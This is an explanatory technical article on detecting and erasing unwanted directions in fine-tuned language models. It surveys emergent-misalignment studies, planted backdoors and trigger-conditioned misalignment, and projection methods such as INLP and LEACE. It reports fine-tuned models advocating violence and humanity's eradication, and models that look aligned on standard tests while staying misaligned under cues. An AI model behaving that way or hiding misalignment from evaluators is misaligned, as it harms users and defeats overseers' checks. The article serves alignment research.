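# Removing unwanted latent directions from fine-tuned models: projection, unlearning and damage to other capabilities

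## What an unwanted direction is and how fine-tuning produces one

An unwanted direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that tracks something the model learned in fine-tuning against its developers' wishes, such as reliance on a shortcut or a bad character trait. The trait, shortcut or trigger response is called the *unwanted factor*, and the direction lets developers measure part of it. Developers can try to delete the direction from the activations while the model runs, delete it permanently from the weights, or train the model further until the behaviour stops. A reduction in the behaviour does not prove that its cause is gone, and even if both are gone, the model can still have lost abilities that its users need.

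### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) to predict the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every input, while the *weights*, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed once training ends.

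*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a *residual stream*. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input ("reading"), computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map ("writing"). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. An addition stays in the stream, where all later layers can read it, unless one of them cancels it.

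The stream has no natural axes. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. A single coordinate, such as the 400th of the 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's stream, therefore need not correspond to anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

### Concepts as directions

A *direction* is a unit vector $v$ in activation space. The dot product $v \cdot x$ gives the position of an activation $x$ along it. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, many concepts correspond to directions. The further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders that the model adjusts on each input. In a classic example from word vectors, the difference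 between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so one vector can represent gender across word pairs.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong form is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Capturing it requires a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of several directions (here, two). The circle may be less smooth than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved early-layer activations around it in equal steps and found that the model's output barely changed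 near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them.

One good example is enough to support the weak form, so it gives little reason to expect that the next concept will have a direction. Whether a researcher finds a direction also depends heavily on how they describe the concept. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99% accuracy. A developer who looks for an unwanted factor under the wrong description may wrongly conclude that it has no direction.

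Directions also crowd each other. On the picture that Engels and colleagues start from, an activation is a sum

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

in which only a few of the strengths $f_i$ differ from zero on any one input, and any two directions are nearly, though not exactly, at right angles. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, and the hypothesis is that models use far more than that. Some overlap is then unavoidable, and deleting one direction shaves a little off others.

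### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a vast body of text and continues training on a much smaller set of examples, changing the weights so that the desired responses become more probable. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

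$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has size $d \times k$, then $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Using a rank of 4 reduced the file needed for a GPT-3 fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. When turning questions into database queries, rank-1 adapters scored 73.4% and rank-64 adapters scored 73.5%. In later experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reported in *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

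The LoRA correction $BAx$ is always a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$. A rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream can therefore add only multiples of one vector at that point, though later layers may spread the effect. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning produces weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings.

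Hu and colleagues also measured what the correction adds to one attention matrix halfway up GPT-3. In the directions that the adapter used, the original matrix had a norm (a measure of size) of 0.32, compared with 21.67 in its own strongest directions and 0.02 in random ones. The correction had a norm of 6.91, more than 21 times the original matrix's norm in the adapter's directions. Training had therefore amplified directions that were already present but weak. These directions in a weight matrix are unlabelled, so the measurement is only suggestive about shortcuts or traits. It does fit the argument that training favours changes that lower the error quickly, and that strengthening a factor the model already has can do so with far fewer examples than building a new one.

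### Three examples

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort short biographies by profession, and most of the nurses in the training data are women. The model very likely has a direction for gender already, since gender is a standard example in the literature on linear representations. Using that direction lowers the training error, so fine-tuning strengthens the link from gender to label, and the finished classifier misclassifies male nurses. The unwanted factor is this reliance on gender, which is narrower than the model's knowledge of gender. The term "gender" is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues note that some researchers have defined it through word pairs such as king and queen and others through sentences about a nurse that invite a stereotype, and that a direction that fits the first definition may not fit the second.

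A *backdoor* is a trained behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. An attacker can plant one by adding examples with a rare phrase to the training data, but very similar behaviour can arise without a secret phrase. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, which a developer who didn't think to test prompts related to fish would have missed.

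The third example is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and no warning to the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then recommended violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. On the standard questions, fine-tuning on insecure code did not have it either if the user asked for the code for educational purposes. The intent behind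 the examples therefore seemed to matter, rather than the code itself.

Later results make that control less clear-cut. Dubiński and colleagues, a team that includes Betley, found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the educational training when the test prompts contained cues from that training. In Nadaf's runs on a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the misalignment rates for the two conditions overlapped. The insecure-code models gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational models gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

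The main result has held up better, with limits. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. Insecure code is also a rather weak cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports more misalignment from training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, stress that all such rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the scoring thresholds. They count a case as emergent only if the prompt and the bad content both lie outside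 the training domain and the model has not simply become less competent.

Wang and colleagues argue that bad code can make a model malicious in general because the model has learned many characters from its pre-training text, including villains, and strengthening a villain makes all the bad training answers more probable at once. They searched a large dictionary of directions, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training data, for those whose activity increased most after fine-tuning. Adding one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf extracted a subspace for reckless speakers from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, separately in four subject areas. The four versions overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would, and adding the subspace to that same model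 produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results are good evidence that the unwanted direction or subspace existed before harmful fine-tuning, at least in those two models.

It is unclear whether there is one such factor. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted how badly a fine-tuned model would answer a prompt from the distance between that prompt and the training data in the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). In one model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04). Domingues and colleagues call the cause contested, which seems right.

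### What removal has to achieve

A successful removal meets four requirements:

1. The unwanted behaviour falls, including on questions that nobody used to design the removal.
2. Its cause is gone, so that neither a trigger nor a little further training brings the behaviour back.
3. The model still performs the task that the fine-tuning was for.
4. It keeps its *neighbouring capabilities*, the wanted abilities whose internal representations overlap with that of the unwanted factor.

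It is much easier to make a misaligned model look aligned on standard questions than to remove the misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model that insecure code had misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and misalignment on their questions fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Their models could also look aligned on standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for output in the form of a Python string.

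Targeting the cause of an unwanted direction can also make the model worse at its task. When Nadaf blocked the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. In the biography classifier, the shortcut helps on biographies with the same imbalance as the training data, so a classifier without it will probably score lower on them. The developer ought to accept that loss, but it looks the same as real damage in a single accuracy figure. Removing everything the model represents about gender may also remove what it needs to match a pronoun to the right person.

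### Retrain, roll back or edit

A developer who finds an unwanted factor in a finished model can repeat the fine-tuning with better data. In principle this is the cleanest option, because the factor never gets stronger. It requires the original data, the money for another run, and some way of telling which examples are to blame. In the biography case, the problem is the proportions of the examples, so no single example is to blame. Removing only some of the bad data can also leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues found misalignment on ordinary tests only when at least a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad, but Dubiński and colleagues still found it with 5% insecure code when the prompt resembled the training data.

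With LoRA, a complete rollback is trivial, since subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights, but the model also loses what it learned of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein instead saved checkpoints during insecure-code training and picked the last one without a statistically significant loss of alignment. Over the seven runs that had become misaligned, these checkpoints kept 93% of the task learning on average, and 75% in the worst run. The method requires saved checkpoints, and it works only if the model learns the task before the damage appears. It therefore can't remove a shortcut that the model relies on to do the task. Some of the damage can also remain, since one early-stopped model behaved much like its fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

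Editing the finished model needs neither the old data nor old checkpoints. The developer runs the model on contrasting examples, computes a direction from the activations, and removes it. Running a model takes far less compute than training it; Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times as many accelerator chips. Anyone with the weights can use this method, including people who downloaded a model that somebody else fine-tuned. It might also remove one factor while leaving the rest of the fine-tuning intact.

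The early evidence on that hope is mixed. In Nadaf's experiments, three different edits to the weights of already misaligned models did not remove the misaligned disposition. The result also depends heavily on which direction is removed. Li and colleagues took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

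## Finding the direction and checking that it is the right one

Researchers mainly compute directions using differences in means, principal components, linear probes or sparse autoencoders. These methods need different data and can give different directions for the same model, so a developer has to test whether the chosen direction affects the behaviour.

### Difference in means

The simplest method averages the activations with the behaviour, averages the activations without it, and subtracts:

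$$v = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert}$$

The division gives $v$ a length of one. Researchers compute $v$ separately for each layer, and often average each response over its tokens first so that long responses don't count more than short ones. The method involves no training, and a few dozen examples can be enough.

The direction contains whatever differs between the two sets of examples used to compute it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ran one aligned and one misaligned answer to each of 50 prompts through the same fine-tuned model. They warn that their direction may encode differences in the answers' wording and subject matter. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) kept the prompts the same and subtracted the original model's average activation from the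 fine-tuned model's. This requires the original model, and it captures everything that fine-tuning changed on those prompts. Persona vectors come from opposing system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and Nadaf also kept the answer identical under both prompts so that its wording could not contribute.

For a backdoor, the natural contrast is between prompts with and without the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, need to know the trigger, but they don't need the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model. They also adjust the difference $\delta$ by subtracting the part that lies along the average ordinary activation $\mu^{o}$:

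$$\tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu^{o} \cdot \delta}{\lVert \mu^{o} \rVert^{2}}\,\mu^{o}$$

The result is at right angles to $\mu^{o}$, so deleting it leaves the average ordinary activation where it was.

One check that takes little compute is to measure how well the two sets of examples separate along the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) did this on 36 datasets, using an index that grows with the gap between the two averages and shrinks with the spread around them. The index predicted how reliably adding the direction changed the model's behaviour. If the two sets overlap heavily, no single shift can move most examples from one side to the other.

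### Principal components of the change

A difference in means gives one vector, but fine-tuning may have changed several things at once. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) applies principal component analysis to the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

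The method needs both models and some text, which can be the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. It doesn't need examples of the unwanted behaviour, which helps when nobody has seen the behaviour yet. The components come without labels, so the researchers read the passages at the two extremes of each one and picked those that seemed to represent an undesired concept. In models trained on insecure code, some of the directions they found responded to text about violence, illegal activities or secrets. Blocking the hand-picked components during fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than blocking random components or the largest ones. In one task, however, the researchers struggled to separate subject-verb agreement from the choice of pronoun.

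### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from an activation $x$. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. The vector $w$, scaled to unit length, is a direction. Training a probe requires labelled examples of both classes but only one model.

A probe can use any difference that helps it classify, however small, so its direction can be far from the difference in means. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) trained probes on 1,255 questions about climate to detect whether a question involved a given value. The probe directions were almost orthogonal to the differences in means between prompts that emphasised the value and neutral prompts (cosines of 0.01 to 0.09). Part of the gap probably comes from using different contrasts, since detecting a value in a question is a different task from expressing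 it in an answer. Even so, a developer can't assume that a direction that works well for detection is also a good one to edit.

Rescaling can also distort the direction a probe finds. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same spread before they train a probe. Converting $w$ back to the original scale means dividing each coordinate by its original spread, which inflates coordinates that hardly vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a probe direction along which the activations varied no more than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but deleting a larger subspace that held the same information eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy.

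### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that breaks activations into a large set of learned directions. It converts an activation into a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Each $f_j$ is the strength of one *latent*, and $d_j$ is its direction. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activations accurately with few active latents, in the hope that each latent will stand for one concept. This requires no labels, but it takes a large number of activations and a lot of computing power. Once trained, the same SAE can be used on many fine-tuned versions of a model, as long as they have not drifted too far from the original.

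Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. Their search had four steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that could bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one's direction to the activations of the original model.
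3. They adjusted the strength for the most promising latents so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the documents that activated these ten most, to work out what each one represented.

Of the ten latents, the toxic persona latent activated on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others activated on sarcasm. The nine latents whose activation rose most were not among the ten, which ranked between 10th and 573rd. The ten also had different effects, with the toxic persona latent leading to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, and a satire latent producing factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single latent, which is a good reason to doubt that one direction captures the whole factor.

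In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four open-weight models. They also found latents for sarcasm and deception, and adding a single latent to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Because activation change is a poor guide to cause, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the first step. For each latent, they estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the latent returned to its average level:

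$$\text{attribution} = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how the model's error on that answer responds to small changes in $a$. A latent scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. Using 35 pairs of answers to the same prompts, the researchers subtracted the scores for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could change misalignment than the top 100 by activation change. The search also needs only one model, though a second helps with testing the results.

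### Prediction and cause

A direction can predict a behaviour perfectly without helping to produce it. For example, a latent that detects a backdoor's trigger phrase is active whenever the backdoor is, but the model may use other latents to produce the response. Prediction can still be useful as an early warning. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment at that level. But a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs evidence that the direction causes it, and there are two standard tests for this.

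One test is to remove the direction from a model that shows the behaviour and see whether the behaviour falls. Another is to add it to a model or prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the first as a test of whether a latent is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient. In that paper, suppressing one latent reduced the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, but that of a refusal backdoor by only 44%.

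Restoring a latent in a misaligned model and subtracting it from the original model can give conflicting evidence about its role. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines latents that became less active after training on bad advice. Restoring the latent whose activity had fallen most, which responds to the start of the assistant's turn, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. But subtracting many of the best realigning latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, but their absence alone does not cause it.

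Both tests need a matched random control, because any sufficiently large change to the activations can disrupt a behaviour. Syed provides a clear example. Four small models from different families had learned from insecure code to put code into answers to ordinary questions. This is a narrower symptom than malicious advice. Subtracting each model's own direction reduced the number of such answers out of 115:

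| Model | Before | After subtracting its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 | 32 |
| Llama | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 |

Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the models and gave mixed results in Gemma. Syed then translated directions from one model family to another. Some translated directions removed up to 46 code answers, but random or orthogonal directions did about as well. The addition test gave much weaker results than the removal test. Adding the direction to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the others.

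Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction can break a backdoor even when no direction has been removed. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies backdoors that switch the output language, therefore counts a removal only if the model still switches at least half the time with the unedited reconstruction. As another control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also removes a direction that has already failed its checks. If that changes the behaviour too, the operation is probably disturbing the model more generally.

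A random control can also be too easy to beat. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, so deleting a random direction often barely changes them. Jiang therefore also compares probe directions with random ones along which the activations vary by a similar amount (within 20%). Nadaf matched the random subspace for rank but not for how much the activations vary along it.

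Removing a direction can have a large effect and still leave the information in the model. Jiang gives a simple example in which a model stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy without any loss. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy but does not change if it uses the second, in which case a researcher may wrongly conclude that the fact was irrelevant. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, probes retrained after the deletion almost always recovered their original accuracy. Deleting directions repeatedly until no probe could beat chance reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random subspaces of equal size.

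### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If all models with emergent misalignment shared one direction, a developer could compute it once and remove it everywhere. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, reported evidence of a shared direction in several fine-tuned versions of one model. They computed the directions as differences in means, and according to Nadaf's account, the cosines between them were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer lowered that model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer lowered it to 4%. Removing the same direction also reduced misalignment by 90% and 78% in models trained on other data with other adapter settings.

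Li and colleagues argue that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. The usual datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice all consist of people asking for advice and getting it. Besides comparing advice with insecure code, Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
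| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The "unpopular tastes" are chat answers such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The direction from dangerous medical advice was closer to the direction from these answers than to the direction from the same advice written as code. A high cosine between two misalignment directions may therefore partly reflect a shared format, but probably not only that, since removing a pure format direction would be unlikely to eliminate 78 to 90% of the misalignment in other models.

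Removing the wrong direction can make a model give many more misaligned answers. Li and colleagues' medical-advice version of Olmo gave 4.48% misaligned answers before any edit. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code version's direction instead raised it to 15.28%. It is unclear why removing a nearly orthogonal direction had such a large effect. The comparison covers only one model and did not test removing a random direction, so some of the increase may come from general disruption.

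Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared machinery behind the directions. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in three versions of a small Qwen model trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Out of 368 candidates, they picked the five heads in each version that pushed activations furthest along its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the output of each version's five heads with the original model's output:

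| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The results are good evidence that advice-trained models share components, though they come from only nine prompts. Since all three datasets have the advice format, the results do not contradict Li and colleagues. They also can't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

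A developer should therefore estimate the direction again on the model being edited, even if a published direction exists for the same base model. The examples should cover the format of the training data and the formats users will see. Both causal tests should then use questions left out of the estimate, along with random controls. Passing the tests does not guarantee that the edit will remove all the misalignment, since removing Olmo's own direction still left more than a quarter of Olmo's misalignment in place.

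### Unrelated content in the estimate

Topic, like format, can get into a direction by accident. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computed directions for ten concepts from balanced examples, and again from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. With one common method, which subtracts an overall average, the skewed examples gave directions that mostly pointed towards the topic (cosine 0.849), and their score on a steering benchmark fell by 46%. Subtracting the known topic direction restored the score.

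The damage from removing such a direction is easy to calculate. Suppose that the estimate is $\hat{v} = s\,w + k\,u$, where $w$ is the topic, $u$ is the unwanted factor, the two are at right angles, and $s^2 + k^2 = 1$. Projection replaces an activation $x$ with $x - (\hat{v} \cdot x)\hat{v}$. An activation $c\,w$, which contains only the topic, becomes

$$c(1 - s^2)\,w - c\,s\,k\,u$$

With $s = 0.849$, the activation loses 72% of its topic component, while an activation that contains only the unwanted factor loses 28% of that factor. The edit would mostly remove the topic and would also push activations from ordinary text about that topic backwards along the unwanted direction.

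In practice, an estimated direction can mix many subjects. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that when a language model listed the themes it found in the effects of one difference-in-means vector, the list included immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. Even a single SAE latent can affect more than the behaviour it is used to control. The latent that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found to be the strongest cause of misalignment was also the strongest cause of the model wrongly endorsing users' beliefs. It responded most to heated political argument, so removing it could well change how the model writes about politics.

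Matching the two sets of examples on topic, length and format, and ideally using the same text in both, can reduce these problems. Matching helps less with the general assistant character, because harmful fine-tuning changes that character too. The latent that OpenAI found to be most suppressed made answers clear, neutral and practical, and Vetter and colleagues also found that misalignment training suppressed features of the assistant's identity. A contrast between the original and the misaligned model will therefore tend to include the loss of the assistant character as well as the new harmful one, and deleting that direction may remove some of what made the model helpful. The developer can estimate the assistant direction separately and remove it from the unwanted one before editing. Nadaf's persona subspace overlapped with the assistant direction (average cosine 0.565), but it still prevented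 misalignment completely after this correction.

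## Erasing a direction from activations by projection

A developer who has found an unwanted direction can remove it while the model runs by subtracting each activation's component along that direction. This doesn't change the weights, so the developer can switch the edit off. The developer can also make the edit permanent by building the same operation into the weights.

### Orthogonal projection and overlap

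For a unit vector $d$ and an activation $h$, *orthogonal projection* computes

$$h' = h - d\,(d \cdot h)$$

The edit sets the activation's component along $d$ to zero. With $d = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the dot product is $2.4 + 0.6 = 3$, so $h' = (3, 1) - (2.4, 1.8) = (0.6, -0.8)$. To delete a subspace, the developer picks perpendicular directions that span it and subtracts the component along each. If the directions weren't perpendicular, this would subtract the part they share more than once.

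Now suppose that a later layer reads a wanted feature along another unit vector $w$. Its reading changes from $w \cdot h$ to

$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - (w \cdot d)(d \cdot h)$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the reading falls from 3 to 0.6, a drop of $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$. The first factor, $w \cdot d$, is the overlap between the two directions and is the same for every input, while the second, $d \cdot h$, depends on the input. The reading of a feature that overlaps heavily with $d$ doesn't change on text where $d \cdot h$ is zero, so a test on unrelated text can miss the damage completely.

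Part of the loss can be an improvement. Suppose the activation consists of a wanted and an unwanted part, $h = f_w w + f_d d$. The original reading is then $f_w + f_d (w \cdot d)$, and its second term is interference from the unwanted factor. After the edit, the reading is

$$f_w\,\big(1 - (w \cdot d)^2\big)$$

In the example, both strengths are about 1.67, so the original reading of 3 was 1.67 of signal and 1.33 of interference. The edit removes all the interference, but also 64% of the signal. The fraction of signal lost is the square of the overlap, so an overlap of 0.1 removes only 1% of the signal, while an overlap of 0.5 removes 25%. Deleting one direction therefore does little damage to most features but a lot to the few that lie close to it. Deleting many directions damages all features, which lose an average of $k/n$ of their signal if a developer deletes $k$ random directions out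 of $n$.

### Mean projection, INLP and R-LACE

*Mean projection* removes each activation's component along the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, which makes the two means equal. With more than two classes, it uses one direction per class, from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class.

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) uses linear probes instead:

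1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Delete the direction of its weight vector by orthogonal projection.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until classifiers do no better than some threshold.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) proved that INLP can delete more directions than necessary when the classifier is a linear regression. The best direction for predicting a concept generally differs from the direction whose deletion makes the concept unpredictable. For example, activations might have two coordinates, each with variance 2, and a covariance of 1 between them. If the first coordinate has a covariance of 1 with the concept and the second has a covariance of 0, deleting the first is enough to stop linear prediction. But the regression's weight vector is proportional to $(2, -1)$, because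 subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. After INLP deletes $(2, -1)$, the remaining activations still have a covariance of $(0.2, 0.4)$ with the concept. A second round then deletes the only direction left, which removes both coordinates entirely.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to erase information about parts of speech (18 classes) from BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Their own method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

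Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that a probe can rely on task features that merely correlate with the concept. For example, a gender probe trained on biographies can put weight on nursing vocabulary, and deleting the probe's direction then damages the model's ability to recognise nurses. Belrose and colleagues cite this work as showing, in theory and in experiments, that INLP also needlessly damages useful information orthogonal to the concept. They add that applying INLP at several layers of a transformer reduces the model's output to gibberish.

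*R-LACE*, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, sets up a contest between a linear classifier $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that may delete only $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{P}\,\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta \cdot P x_n\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's error in predicting the label $y_n$ from the projected activation. The classifier is trained to minimise the total error, while the projection is chosen to maximise it. INLP optimises only the classifier. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the direction of covariance between the activations and the label. With two classes, mean projection deletes the same direction. For classification in general, R-LACE searches for a solution by alternating small steps for the classifier and the projection. To make the search manageable, it temporarily allows blends of projections as well as true ones. The developer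 should choose the smallest $k$ that prevents the classifier from predicting the label.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared INLP with mean projection by erasing grammatical information from BERT and measuring how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions:

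| Edit | Grammatical role (41 classes) | Fine part of speech (45) | Coarse part of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

For grammatical role, INLP used 779 projections and mean projection used 41. In the first two columns, INLP did less damage than the random control, so we can't tell from the collapse whether BERT depends on the grammar. The effect of mean projection is much easier to interpret, because random deletions of the same size barely mattered. When the researchers gave the correct grammatical labels back to the edited model, accuracy recovered to about 97% in all three cases after mean projection, but to only 87% for grammatical role after INLP, which suggests that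 INLP had destroyed other information too.

### Linear guardedness and the LEACE formula

A linear eraser has succeeded when no linear classifier can predict the concept from the erased activations better than a constant guess, a property called *linear guardedness*. Belrose and colleagues proved that activations have this property if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

If all classes have the same mean $m$, no linear classifier $b + Wx$ can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. With such a loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss at the average prediction. The classifier's average loss on each class is therefore at least its loss at the class mean, so it can't do better than always guessing $b + Wm$. Conversely, if no linear classifier beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, then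 moving $W$ slightly away from zero can't improve on that guess. This is possible only if the class means are equal.

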